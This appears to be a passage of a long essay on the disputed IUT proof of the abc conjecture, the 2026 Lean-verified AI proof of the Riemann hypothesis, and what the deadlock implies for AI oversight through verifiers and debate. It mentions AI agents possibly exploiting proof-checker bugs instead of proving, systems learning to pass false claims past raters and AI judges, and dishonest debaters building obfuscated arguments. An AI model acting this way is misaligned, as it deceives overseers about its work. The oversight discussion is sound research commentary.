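Hiraku Nakajima, a former member of the board, told Nature that such cases are common and break no rule as long as the author stays out of the review. Fesenko's *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes* lists Nakajima, Kashiwara, Tamagawa and Takuro Mochizuki (not Shinichi, the author) among the specially appointed editors who decided to publish. If that list is right, Nakajima was commenting on a decision he had helped make, though what he said about the practice is true.

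Fesenko defends the choice of journal as well as the procedure. IUT relies heavily on anabelian geometry, and he says 90 per cent of the world's experts in that field are based in Japan, so PRIMS could easily obtain expert opinions. He also points out that Euler and Grothendieck published some of their best papers in their own departments' journals.

These are good answers to the charge that Mochizuki approved his own work, and there is no evidence that he did. They answer the worry about independence less well. If nearly all the experts work in one country, many of them at or near Mochizuki's institute, it is harder to find a referee with some distance from him. That is a reason to look for referees elsewhere in arithmetic geometry, the wider field that includes anabelian geometry. Fesenko's argument also gives no reason to discount Stix, who is himself an expert in anabelian geometry.

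The case against publication rests more on how the editors handled Scholze and Stix's objection than on who edited the journal. By April 2020 Scholze and Stix's report had been online for a year and a half. Woit wrote in his 2020 post, *Latest on abc*, that it was unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof of an important result while experts were publicly saying that the proof was flawed. Tamagawa said at the press conference that the proof had not fundamentally changed in response to the criticism, though the published version would include some comments on the criticism. Mehrmann said that if the editors had "waved away these criticisms" and published without major revisions, it would reflect badly on them and on Mochizuki.

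Outsiders know little about the refereeing. In a preface, the editors thank "several mathematicians" who agreed to referee the papers, without naming them, as is normal. They have not published any part of the reports. According to a machine translation that a reader posted under Woit's *ABC is Still a Conjecture* (2021), Tamagawa, one of the editors who accepted the proof, later told a Japanese news outlet that the counterarguments had been exhausted and that the two sides might remain "parallel", with their disagreement unresolved. He hoped that young researchers would read the papers seriously.

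Taylor Dupuy, who thought Scholze and Stix's report was no reason to reject the proof, considered it possible that five first-rate international referees had understood the proof and found it complete. He noted that PRIMS had traditionally been a journal of very high quality, but he also wrote that so many details were missing that the text was not a proof in the traditional sense. Another mathematician, who spoke to Nature anonymously, sympathised with the referees, asking what chance one referee had if the best people in the field had tried to work out what was going on and failed.

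### What the acceptance is worth

Acceptance by a good journal is evidence that a proof is correct because referees would usually reject a false one, so the strength of that evidence depends on how likely these referees were to catch a mistake of this kind. Suppose a reader gives a proof a 10 per cent chance of being correct before it is accepted. If referees accept 90 per cent of correct proofs and 5 per cent of flawed ones, acceptance raises that chance to 67 per cent. If the referees share the author's reading of the doubtful step and would accept 60 per cent of flawed proofs, acceptance raises it to only 14 per cent.

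The percentages are invented, but the second case is probably closer to this one. Nearly everyone who claimed to understand IUT belonged to a small group around its author, and the editors presumably wanted referees who understood it. The verdict also adds little, since some people in that group were already known to consider the proof correct.

A referee's reply to Scholze and Stix would have been more useful than the decision to accept the papers. Woit suggested that the editors could publish the substance of any such reply without naming the referee. He thought it extremely implausible that one existed and everyone involved was keeping it secret. He also speculated that some referees may have feared for their careers if they rejected the papers. Nothing public supports that, and such fear isn't needed to explain the acceptance, since a referee who sincerely reads the last step as Mochizuki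 does would also have accepted the papers.

Mathematicians don't normally treat publication as the end of checking. Woit points to the rules of the Millennium Prizes, for which abc would have been a natural choice. A proof must be published and "have general acceptance in the mathematics community two years after" publication before a committee considers it. The IUT papers were published in March 2021, and two years later they were still far from general acceptance.

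PRIMS endorsed the proof by publishing it, but zbMATH carries Scholze's critical review of it, so someone who looks up the papers will now find conflicting judgments.

Mochizuki counts five papers on IUT in two peer-reviewed journals. The fifth, by Mochizuki and colleagues, gives explicit estimates and appeared in the Kodai Mathematical Journal in 2022, according to the list in *Guides on the IUT theory of Shinichi Mochizuki*. Its estimates take Corollary 3.12, the disputed step, from the earlier work. A referee could check all of the paper's new arguments without judging the corollary, so its publication isn't a second verdict on that step.

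### Who has to do the explaining

The argument over who must explain the proof began within three months of its release. In her November 2012 post, O'Neil argued that proof is "a social construct" and that someone who has convinced only themselves has not proved anything. In her view, whoever claims a proof is responsible for convincing others, who have no duty to try to understand it. She contrasted Mochizuki with Andrew Wiles, who lectured on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, fixed a hole in it with Richard Taylor and then explained the new version. Grigori Perelman wrote only an outline of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, but he used a well-known method and answered experts' questions.

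O'Neil said that Mochizuki had not proved abc "even if the stuff in his manuscript is correct". If another mathematician, M, rewrote it in normal language, she thought the result should be called the "Mochizuki and M Theorem". She made the same argument to a journalist a few months later: "You don't get to say you've proved something if you haven't explained it" (mathbabe, *Caroline Chen on the ABC Conjecture*, 2013).

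Perelman's case also supports the opposite view, because everyone still calls it Perelman's proof even though other mathematicians did much of the explaining and their detailed accounts took until 2006. Mizan Khan, commenting under *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, gave another example. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a solution of the class number one problem, which asks for all the imaginary quadratic fields in which factorisation into primes is unique. Number theorists didn't accept it until the late 1960s, when Bryan Birch and Harold Stark showed that it was essentially correct. Their work didn't change whether Heegner's argument was valid, but it allowed other mathematicians to rely on it.

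This suggests a weaker version of O'Neil's claim that is easier to defend. An argument's validity doesn't depend on who understands it, but other people have no reason to rely on it until someone they can question has explained it. In 2012 she was also judging very early, since three months is not long for papers of this size, but by 2017 lack of time was no longer an excuse.

In his October 2025 report, Mochizuki places the burden on his critics. He describes IUT as an established theory that has passed peer review and that mathematicians have verified "countless times". He points out that Scholze and Stix have never published their manuscript in a peer-reviewed journal, and says they have turned down many offers to continue the discussion by e-mail, on Zoom or in person. He also quotes the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should not announce a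 new theorem until they believe they can promptly supply the whole proof, because an unsupported claim can hold up other people's work.

That passage is at least as awkward for Mochizuki as for his critics. It was he, not Scholze and Stix, who announced a new theorem about abc, and the details people have been requesting since 2015 concern the step on which the theorem depends. A disputed proof can also block research in the way the code describes, because others working on the problem can't be sure whether anything is left to prove.

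Another defence appeared in the comments under *ABC is Still a Conjecture*. A reader who signed as DrB worried that if experts had to answer every criticism, people outside the field could hold up publication indefinitely with their misunderstandings. The worry is fair when the complaint is that a paper is too long or too strange, and an author can reasonably ignore many such complaints. It doesn't apply to a reader who has studied the papers and identifies the exact step where the argument stops making sense. Mochizuki had such a reader from December 2017, and it was up to him to explain that step. Scholze and Stix, who claimed in 2018 that the strategy could not be repaired, needed to justify that claim, and they haven't fully done so either.

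### A million dollars for a flaw

In 2023 Nobuo Kawakami funded prizes connected with IUT, including the million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper that shows an essential flaw.

The million-dollar offer looks like a sign of confidence, and it gives critics a reason to write their objections down carefully. But the prize is hard to win even if the critics are right. Scholze and Stix's main claim is that the papers contain no proof of the corollary, and it is much harder to show that an argument is missing than that a statement is false. If abc is true, critics can't settle the matter with a counterexample. Timothy Chow, a mathematician who commented under Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, made a similar point about Lean. He said that critics can formally disprove a claimed theorem but can't formally prove that someone who claims to have a proof is bluffing, because that person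 can always reply that the critic has not understood the text.

A successful claim to the prize would also have to go through a journal, which would leave one refereed paper contradicting four others. For these reasons, it would mean little if nobody collected the money. Chow thought that offering several million dollars for a Lean formalization would be more informative, because either someone would produce a proof or it would be obvious even to non-mathematicians that nobody had.

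### Boyd's report and the state of the field

By 2025 most number theorists had stopped following the affair. Woit had written in 2021 that belief in the proof was limited to a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham, and he later turned down several requests to write about supposed news. But James Douglas Boyd, who runs the website SciSci Research, was in contact with Mochizuki from the autumn of 2023 and published *IUT: Inside the Controversy* in September 2025.

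Boyd tried to explain how Mochizuki thinks and why most mathematicians will probably never accept the proof. In the comments under Woit's post, he compared the theory to a program with a syntax error. If the left side of the faulty line is on one computer and the right side is on another, neither computer reports an error. In his analogy, the labels in IUT separate the two sides in this way, while Scholze and Stix ran the whole program on one machine.

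Boyd also tried to explain Mochizuki's "∈-loops", sets that are members of themselves, which Mochizuki has long given as a reason for using separate universes and labels. Boyd traced the loops to the way IUT treats a selection of primes as if it were the set of all primes. If the selection belongs to the whole and also equals the whole, he reasoned, then it belongs to itself. This confuses being part of a set with being a member of it. The set containing 2 and 3 is part of the set of primes, but it isn't a member, because it isn't a prime. Boyd himself said the real issue is treating a part of the primes as equivalent to all of them, rather than the loops.

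David Michael Roberts thought worrying about such loops was a sign that something had gone wrong. One of the usual axioms of set theory forbids a set to contain itself, but number theory works just as well without that axiom, so a theory about elliptic curves shouldn't depend on whether it holds.

Mochizuki replied in October, in the report that also contains his remarks on the burden of proof. He called Boyd's article "a highly irresponsible piece of amateur journalism" and listed qualifications Boyd lacked, including a doctorate and research papers in the field. He felt betrayed because he remembered Boyd telling him that Scholze and Stix's main assertions were obviously absurd. Boyd says he became sympathetic to their argument over time.

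Boyd's qualifications have no bearing on whether he is right, but Mochizuki has a fair complaint about the article's content. Boyd wrote that Scholze and Stix had derived a contradiction from the set-up of IUT. They derived it from a simplified version, after identifying the copies, and the dispute is about whether that identification is allowed. One commenter found the article "quite garbled" and feared that it made a question of correctness look like a question of philosophy. In a letter to Woit, Joshi complained that Boyd mentioned neither classical Teichmüller theory nor the principle in Mochizuki's papers that Joshi considers the key to the subject. Woit, however, thought Boyd had explained Mochizuki's thinking better than Mochizuki had.

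Boyd's report on anabelian geometry may be the more valuable part of his account. The researchers studying the reconstruction methods in the IUT papers work partly through a network connected with the CNRS, the French national research organisation. Most of them have no interest in abc, and their questions about recovering a field or a curve from a group don't depend on Corollary 3.12.

Boyd's article also mentions that Stix is collaborating with people close to RIMS. This suggests that anabelian geometers can disagree about the corollary and still work together on the rest of their subject, though a commenter under Woit's post rightly objected that it was no argument for IUT.

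## Computer-checked AI proofs and the December 2026 announcement on abc

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is far longer than Mochizuki's four papers, and Lean experts accepted it within about a day although nobody had read it through. On 8 December, news outlets reported that Alpöge had also announced a proof of abc. So far he has released only the statement of the abc result.

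### A proof released as code

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, whose values depend on all the primes, is zero only at points with real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the expected number.

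Alpöge posted a four-page note and the source code of a Lean proof, but no paper. The code also proves a generalized form of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called the proof unreadable to humans.

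### The machine checks

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof on the university's computers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he scanned all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, then ran four checks.

1. He compiled the whole proof. Lean processed all 175,187 files without an error.
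2. He listed the axioms behind the five main theorems. Only Lean's three standard axioms appeared, so no "sorry" is hidden in the chain of reasoning.
3. He replayed every file through Lean's kernel, the small program that has the final say on whether a proof is valid. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and in principle such a program could tamper with the record of what Lean has proved. A replay sends the finished proofs through the kernel again.
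4. He ran a second kernel, nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently. It checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five main theorems depend on, and found no errors.

All four checks had finished by 21 November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had been even quicker. His compile finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of release (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), and nanoda accepted the proof a little over two hours later. He also confirmed that his 8,322 compiled files from Lean's library Mathlib matched the official copies byte for byte. The definition of the zeta function comes from Mathlib, so anyone who altered it could have proved a different theorem under the same name.

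The second kernel mattered because proof checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some Lean users wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without explicit instructions, but it would matter most for a proof that only an AI has read.

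Lean's developers responded with a checker called con-leche. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in ordinary set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. Con-ron, a translation of the checker into another programming language, makes it unlikely that a compiler bug would go unnoticed, because the same bug would have to be in both compilers.

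Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision, so the same family of models found the proof, wrote one of the checkers and helped Rubinstein and Sutherland run their checks. The checks are fixed computations that anyone can repeat, so this overlap does not make acceptance depend on Claude's opinion of the proof. The two older checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the proof.

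On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof on the grounds that the formal statement is correct, the code compiles and proves that statement, and the proof is valid. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The checkers worked on this export, so malicious code in the source files could not affect them. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that experts say the claim checks out.

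### The part left to people

None of these programs can check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena shows how easily a statement can go wrong with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. The statement compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because a valid proof then establishes much less than readers suppose.

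This took little work for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The formal statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

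Other theorems need far more reading. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena's post, whose author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code, and for around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

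### One day and fourteen years

The Lean community accepted the Riemann proof in about a day, whereas mathematicians have argued over IUT for more than fourteen years. Better understanding of the Riemann proof does not explain the difference. Neither proof would meet Cathy O'Neil's 2013 rule that you haven't proved something if you haven't explained it.

Unfamiliar language is not the main difference either. Alpöge's code contains a huge number of intermediate definitions, and nobody had to judge whether they were natural or kept too many copies of the same object. They only had to lead to a theorem stated in familiar terms. The abc conjecture can be stated with even fewer terms than the Riemann hypothesis: coprime numbers, the radical and powers. If Mochizuki's group completed a Lean proof of abc using Hodge theaters, a sceptic could accept the result without learning what a Hodge theater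 is.

Alpöge's proof is complete down to the last step, while the IUT papers leave a step that readers cannot fill in. Mochizuki could not have released Lean code in 2012, because Lean did not exist yet, and formalizing papers of that length in an older proof assistant would have taken years. Length is much less of an obstacle now. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. If someone can explain why Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, writing that argument in Lean should be feasible.

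People are slowly coming to understand the Riemann proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, and by the next day six kernels had accepted it in Rubinstein's tests. Rubinstein has also been writing a human-readable account with the help of several AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

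Rubinstein's draft and Project LANA's account of IUT both derive a famous result from statements they do not prove. The inequality that Rubinstein's draft leaves unproved has a proof in the Lean code, and the remaining work is to translate it, whereas nobody has a complete proof of LANA's equation in any language.

### The announcement on abc

The abc announcement came 18 days after the Riemann proof. Alpöge wrote that he and a colleague, who is anonymous for now, had obtained the new results a couple of days after the earlier proof, "heavily heavily using Claude" (quoted in Hunt). A fuller account on the Chinese portal NetEase, *刚刚，Claude爆破数论领域，宣称解决abc猜想等数十个数学难题* (网易, 2026), reports that the first item on Alpöge's list is abc over the rational numbers and over number fields in general, together with Szpiro's conjecture.

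The announced version is stronger than the usual conjecture in two ways. First, its constants are explicit, so one could calculate them. Second, it is optimal to first order, meaning the main term has the best possible coefficient: log c is at most log rad(abc) plus comparatively small terms.

The list also includes dozens of other problems, among them Vojta's conjecture, the Bombieri–Lang conjecture and an "effective" Mordell conjecture. Gerd Faltings proved the original Mordell conjecture, that a curve of genus 2 or more has only finitely many rational points, in 1983, but his proof gives no way to tell when one has found them all. An effective version would give a limit on how far one has to search. Alpöge also lists a new proof of an extended Riemann hypothesis, which he expects to outlast the one he released in November.

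The results on this list are not independent, so its length is less implausible than it may look. Vojta's conjecture includes abc and the Mordell conjecture as special cases, so one sufficiently strong theorem could yield many of the others. For the same reason, the number of results is not extra evidence for any of them, and an error in the central argument could invalidate most of the proofs.

Hunt quotes Alpöge as writing that "the key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition", and the announcement mentions a candidate for "absolute shtuki". Shtukas are objects from the number theory of function fields, where the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis was proved decades ago. Number theorists have long wanted something similar for ordinary numbers, and Scholze has worked on a p-adic version. These details don't show whether the new argument has anything in common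 with IUT.

Spider's Web noted that there was no proof to check as of 8 December. Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) reported that mathematicians would have to examine the results once the proofs appeared. Alpöge's last announcement of this kind was correct, which is a good reason to take the claim seriously, but he released the complete code with that one. For abc, the public has less of his argument than it had of Mochizuki's in August 2012, when all four papers were online.

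People can start their part of the work with the 41 statement files. For abc, they need to check the order of the quantifiers. If the formal statement allowed a different constant κ for each triple, instead of one for all triples, it would be trivially true, because κ could always be chosen larger than c. They also need to check that the statement requires a and b to be coprime. Without that condition it is false, since 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ has radical 2 for every n. The version over number fields needs more care because it also involves heights, prime ideals and the discriminant of the field.

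Neither Mochizuki, Scholze nor Stix is known to have responded by 8 December.

### The truth of abc and the validity of IUT

If the new proof is correct, Mochizuki's conclusion about abc is true, but a proof by another route won't show that his argument is valid. An invalid method can give a right answer, as when striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. The same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3.

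A proof of abc that doesn't use Theorem 3.11 or Corollary 3.12 can't supply the step between the two that Scholze and Stix found missing, so they would only have to retract the title of their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*.

The news should make someone slightly more confident in IUT, because it would rule out the possibility that IUT fails because abc is false. Suppose a reader thought abc was 90 per cent likely to be true and gave Mochizuki's proof a 5 per cent chance of being valid. The proof can be valid only if abc is true, so learning that abc is true raises the 5 per cent to 5/0.9, or about 5.6 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the change is small for anyone who already expected abc to be true, as most number theorists did.

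Corollary 3.12 would not follow either, because one cannot simply reverse Mochizuki's derivation of the final bound. The derivation uses an upper estimate for the size of the hull, whereas proving the corollary requires a lower estimate. With such an estimate and strong enough explicit bounds, someone might prove the corollary's inequality without Mochizuki's argument. Even then, the claim that the inequality follows from Theorem 3.11 would be as doubtful as before.

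This also affects the attempts to formalize IUT. Once Lean has a proof of abc from any source, a later file can prove abc again by citing it. Lean's list of axioms would not reveal the citation, because it doesn't show the theorems a proof uses. A Lean proof of abc would therefore no longer be enough to vindicate Mochizuki. His group would have to show that the proof uses Theorem 3.11 and establishes the disputed comparison, for example by proving LANA's equation.

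A proof of abc that does not depend on IUT might be a relief to anabelian geometers. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes their efforts to stop the dispute from overshadowing their subject. With such a proof, they could study Mochizuki's reconstruction methods without seeming to take a position on a famous open problem.

### Could it test IUT's explicit bounds?

Explicit constants would allow a direct comparison with the inequality that Mochizuki and colleagues published in 2022. Take their case ε = 1, in which |abc| is at most 16 times the larger of exp(1.7·10³⁰) and rad(abc)⁶. Suppose the new theorem gives a constant K, at least 1, such that

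c ≤ K·rad(abc)^1.5

for every coprime triple. If the square root of the radical is at least K, then c is at most rad(abc)², and the product abc, which is less than c³, is less than rad(abc)⁶. If the square root of the radical is less than K, then the radical is less than K², so c is less than K⁴ and the product is less than K¹². Either way, the 2022 inequality follows as long as K is no more than about exp(1.4·10²⁹), a number with some 6·10²⁸ digits.

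So even a new theorem with a very poor constant would prove this case without IUT, though smaller values of ε would need a separate comparison. Dupuy and Hilado's inequalities, which they derived by assuming Corollary 3.12, might become unconditional in the same way.

The application to Fermat's Last Theorem would also become easier to compare. Fesenko's *Anabelian geometry — IUT — effective abc — applications* also mentions the short derivation from c < rad(abc)², which still works with a constant κ on the right side. If c < κ·rad(abc)², a solution of xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ would satisfy zᵖ < κ·z⁶. Since z is at least 2, p would have to be less than 6 + log₂ κ. For κ equal to a million, only exponents up to 25 would remain. The argument from IUT, by itself, covers only exponents above 1.615·10¹⁴.

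A better upper bound would make IUT's bounds unnecessary, but it could not contradict them, just as a proof that a quantity is at most 50 does not contradict a proof that it is at most 100. To refute IUT's estimates, someone would have to find a curve that exceeds them or prove that one exists. The curves that Masser found already require an error term almost as large as Mochizuki's. A proof that some curves require a much larger one would contradict the fourth IUT paper, which would mean that either Corollary 3.12 or the calculation that follows it is wrong.

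## What the deadlock implies for judging a stronger or unfamiliar prover

Many plans for supervising advanced AI rest on the hope that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check that they are correct. Researchers call this difference the generator–verifier gap. If it is wide enough, a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system.

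The IUT dispute casts doubt on that hope. The checkers were among the best number theorists in the world, weaker than Mochizuki only in the language he had invented, yet they could not settle whether his argument works.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties of a good verifier. Its acceptance of an answer tracks whether the answer is true, checking an answer takes far less work than producing one, and a system trained to get its approval cannot learn to do so with false claims. According to the paper, only formally grounded domains have such verifiers, namely proof checkers, running programs and the rules of games. Under enough training pressure, systems learn to get false claims past human raters and AI judges.

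Measurements on AI models partly support the hope. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to frontier mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. That is a low bar, though, because a model that approved every step would be right about all the steps it had written correctly.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares how well models write proofs and how well they check them, using 31 problems. Skill at writing proofs barely predicted overall skill at checking them (a rank correlation of 0.21), though it did predict how many invalid proofs a model rejected (0.78). GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was good at writing proofs and catching errors, but it also rejected many valid proofs. Some weaker models accepted too many invalid proofs and had similar overall scores. So neither a strong mathematician's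 rejection of a proof nor a lenient reader's approval is decisive by itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which surveys research on the gap between generating and verifying, also cites work on tasks where models are better at generating.

### What easy checking requires

For checking a proof to be easier than finding one, the prover and the judge need to mean the same things by their words. The proof also has to come in steps small enough for the judge to assess one at a time. And when the two disagree, they have to be able to narrow the disagreement to a question the judge can answer.

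The IUT papers fail the first condition at the point that matters. The word "linked" has no content in its plainest sense. Project LANA's members doubt that anyone can define "shared" precisely, and say only that it typically means a property can be proved on each side using just the structures that the link matches. They find a similar fault in Scholze and Stix's report, which gives no separate mathematical definition of the "blurring" it dismisses.

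The second condition holds for most of the text. Several readers got through hundreds of pages without finding an error, then stopped at the proof of Corollary 3.12. A few unusually large steps are enough to keep readers from verifying a proof that is otherwise easy to check.

The third condition partly holds. The disagreement did shrink, from four papers to one corollary and then to LANA's single equation. But there is no written proof of that equation to check, so a checker would have to find one. Checking is easier than finding only where the prover has written the argument down, so the generator–verifier gap closes at the missing step, however wide it is elsewhere.

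A gap in a proof need not cause a deadlock. *GenLimitLib* (2026) presents a Lean library about algorithms that learn to generate a language from examples. Building it exposed a gap in a published proof by Charikar and Pabbaraju. The proof uses a procedure that inserts languages into an ordered list and stores, for each one, a group of languages with the largest finite overlap. The doubtful claim was that the stored group remains the best choice as more languages join the list. Unlike the disputed step in IUT, this claim was precise enough for someone else to test. *GenLimitLib* gives a short repair that keeps the original algorithm and theorem, and Lean checked it.

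### How to read a long silence

A judge who can't follow a proof may still draw conclusions from how other people fare with it. Using illustrative numbers, suppose a mathematician initially gives Mochizuki's proof a 70 per cent chance of being right. Years later, no independent expert can explain it. Suppose the chance of this happening is 10 per cent if the proof is right and 60 per cent if it is wrong.

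Of 1,000 such proofs, 700 would be right and 300 wrong. There would be no one able to explain 70 of the right proofs and 180 of the wrong ones. So 70 of the 250 unexplained proofs would be right, and the mathematician's confidence falls from 70 to 28 per cent.

Now suppose that a correct proof in such an unfamiliar language has a 30 per cent chance of meeting with silence. Then 210 of the right proofs do, along with the same 180 wrong ones, so the mathematician should be 54 per cent confident that the proof is right. Changing only the assumption about how often correct proofs meet with silence moves the mathematician from thinking the proof probably wrong to thinking it slightly more likely right than wrong.

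Mochizuki blames a vicious circle in which experts won't study the papers until they are confident in the theory, and this explanation supports the higher figure. If hardly anybody studies a proof, silence is almost no evidence against it. If the chance of silence were 90 per cent for a right proof and 95 per cent for a wrong one, confidence in the proof would fall only to 69 per cent. Mochizuki's explanation fits the first months well, since Science News reported that few people were still trying after half a year.

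It fits the later years less well. In his April 2026 report, Mochizuki describes explaining IUT to arithmetic geometers who knew Lean well, apparently LANA's members. He says the atmosphere was friendly and productive, but the discussions still recreated the same vicious circle "in a 'laboratory'", which his group's Lean code then overcame. But LANA wrote in July that the code had not got past the disputed step. These geometers were willing to study the theory and had Hoshi to teach them, so hostility and lack of interest can't explain why they got stuck. Their difficulty is better evidence against the written proof than the silence of people who never read it.

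Joshi (2024), in *Report on Scholze Stix Mochizuki controversy*, explains the silence differently. He writes that mathematicians widely accepted Scholze and Stix's report because neither Mochizuki nor his "experts" could provide satisfactory answers or examples. He also thinks that rejecting a proof requires fully understanding its ideas and saying precisely what is wrong with it. That standard is fair for calling a proof wrong, but mathematicians can reasonably decline to rely on a proof without meeting it.

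The calculation has two further weaknesses. First, it depends on what counts as an "independent" explanation. If Yamashita's survey does, there was no silence to treat as evidence. Second, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. If the early readers' failure and LANA's were unrelated, each with the original chances of 10 and 60 per cent, the confidence would fall to 6 per cent. But if both failures come from the same unclear passage, the second adds little to the first, and the confidence stays near 28 per cent.

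People could test an AI prover on many problems with known answers and measure, rather than guess, how often it fails to explain a right answer and how often it fails to explain a wrong one. Nobody can do that for Mochizuki, who has written only one proof of this kind.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue about an answer, narrowing their disagreement each round until a human can judge what is left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The argument narrows to a single call to a software library, then to which version of the library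 is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

The IUT dispute resembles such a debate, although this comparison is an inference that Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not make. Mochizuki and his critics did what debaters are supposed to do and found the one step they disagree on. The process failed at the end because the remaining question was whether that step follows from the theorem before it. A judge needs most of the theory to understand that question, when it should have been as simple as which version is installed.

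In a recursive debate, the prover would have to break that step into smaller claims or lose the round. No one could impose such a rule on Mochizuki, and the two sides had not agreed to accept any judge's ruling.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions, which ran into several problems that also appear in the dispute over IUT. One was that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement early on and choose its meaning later. The remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of each statement, which did not know how the debate had gone since. Scholze and Stix complain of a similar ambiguity in the word "pilot", though nobody suggests that Mochizuki used it dishonestly. An AI system can be saved and questioned in this way, but Mochizuki can't now be asked what he meant in 2012 as he would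 have answered before he knew the objection.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they could not fix the problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number that is known not to be prime but was too large for anyone to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this with two statements, that it has none below some number X and that it has none above X. One of the statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors lie. The honest debater uses a standard test to prove that the number is composite, and the dishonest one replies that there must be a mistake somewhere in that proof too, so the judge hears the same complaint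 from both sides.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone, because the judge can see that finding the factors is much harder than running the test. But they could build more natural examples for all the physics questions they were studying. In these, the debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After repeating this many times, the debater has plenty of plausible false claims to argue from.

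Checking steps at random is unlikely to find a flaw in a long argument that has only one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, a judge who checks 50 has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If 100 steps are flawed, the chance of finding at least one is over 99 per cent. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or if its conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes. In a mathematical proof, a single mistake invalidates the argument unless somebody can repair it.

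For several years, critics of Mochizuki's proof could not name a definite error. Since 2018, everyone has known which step is in dispute, but the two sides still disagree about whether it is valid. A method that only helps a judge locate a flaw would therefore not have settled the dispute.

A stronger prover could cause both kinds of trouble unintentionally. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in terms an AI understands but too long for the AI to write out in terms humans can understand. Mochizuki is in a similar position. He finds the logic of the last step simple, but his readers need hundreds of pages of preparation to understand it.

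### Probabilities in place of refutations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to reduce the problem of obfuscation by changing the critic's task. In their protocol, a prover breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator never has to find the mistake. If the prover can't reliably point to an unreasonable probability, the estimator wins.

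"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest prover can win if it can break the problem into solvable parts in a stable way. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computing power as the prover, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated.

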